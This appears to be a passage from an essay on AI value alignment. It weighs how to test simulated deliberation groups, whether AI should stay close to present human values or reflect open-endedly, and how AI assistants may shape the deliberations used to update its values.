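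Rerunning the process is a better safeguard, but stable results alone aren't enough. The simulated groups that Jang and colleagues studied would have passed a simple stability test, because their starting positions usually made little difference to where they finished. Yet on five of the seven questions, the real population's view lay outside the entire range of the groups' final positions. The population hadn't deliberated, so this doesn't prove that the groups were wrong. But if a process reaches the same conclusion wherever it starts, its participants' views may not be affecting the result.

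A useful test therefore has to check for sensitivity as well as stability. The result should stay roughly the same when researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the speakers, and change when they give the participants different values. Researchers would also need to compare some results with those of real minipublics. Leike considers that comparison the closest to what matters most, and also the most expensive. Even then, somebody has to decide what shouldn't matter. Most people would agree that the order of speakers shouldn't, but Carlsmith's novel is a much harder case.

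### Staying close to present values, or reflecting without limit

In dealings between people, Yudkowsky advises that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend shouldn't claim to know what Fred really wants. Applied to AI, this suggests keeping reflection within what people can follow and endorse. The forum evidence supports such limits fairly well. It shows people revising their views over days or months, for reasons that they and others can examine, but contains nothing comparable for reflection that goes much further. Since small differences in r lead to very different endpoints, it would be safer for AI to reflect in short steps and for real people to check each one.

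But it's unclear which present views the AI should stay close to. Many people have barely thought about pension reform, so staying close to their current answers would mostly preserve their lack of information. It might be better to stay close to people's values than to their policy attitudes, because forums seem to change values less, though the evidence is thin. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes something more basic still, which is to base the definition of human values on how people evolved.

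The case for open-ended reflection is that present values may be seriously wrong. Yudkowsky points out that racial segregation on American buses was within living memory and people then treated it as normal. He wants the AI to look far enough ahead to find the practices that will horrify our descendants, which he suggests may include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Under Leike's approach, an AI built in a slave-owning society would have represented that society's values, and enslaved people would have had to wait until enough of its members changed their minds.

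In a later series of essays, Carlsmith discusses the related concern that AI alignment is an attempt to gain too much control over the values that guide the future. He also stresses that our present values include tolerance and respect for values unlike our own. So staying close to them needn't mean forcing every future generation to share our opinions.

Forums give the open-ended view some support, because they show that people's considered opinions can differ a lot from their initial ones. Stopping at the first answer can therefore miss what people would think after reflection. But no forum has shown that longer reflection brings people closer to moral truth, or even that it would bring different groups to the same conclusion.

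Yudkowsky also suggested, as a compromise, that the AI use distant reflection more readily to warn people than to steer them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our far-future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This fits the idea that reflection is better at ruling things out. But the compromise isn't neutral, because a veto on new policies protects existing practices. It would have done nothing for enslaved people unless the AI could also forbid those practices. Yudkowsky soon stopped treating these rules as part of the initial design, partly because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace whatever the programmers had started with.

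Anchoring the system to human deliberations also works less well if AI influences those deliberations. Leike would update his system by recording new deliberations as people's values changed. Participants would use AI assistants while they deliberated, and many would already have spent years talking to chatbots about religion, politics and how to live. The new recordings would then partly reflect the influence of earlier models. Developers could estimate the assistants' effect by randomly assigning some groups to deliberate without AI, but they couldn't remove the effect of participants' past conversations with chatbots.
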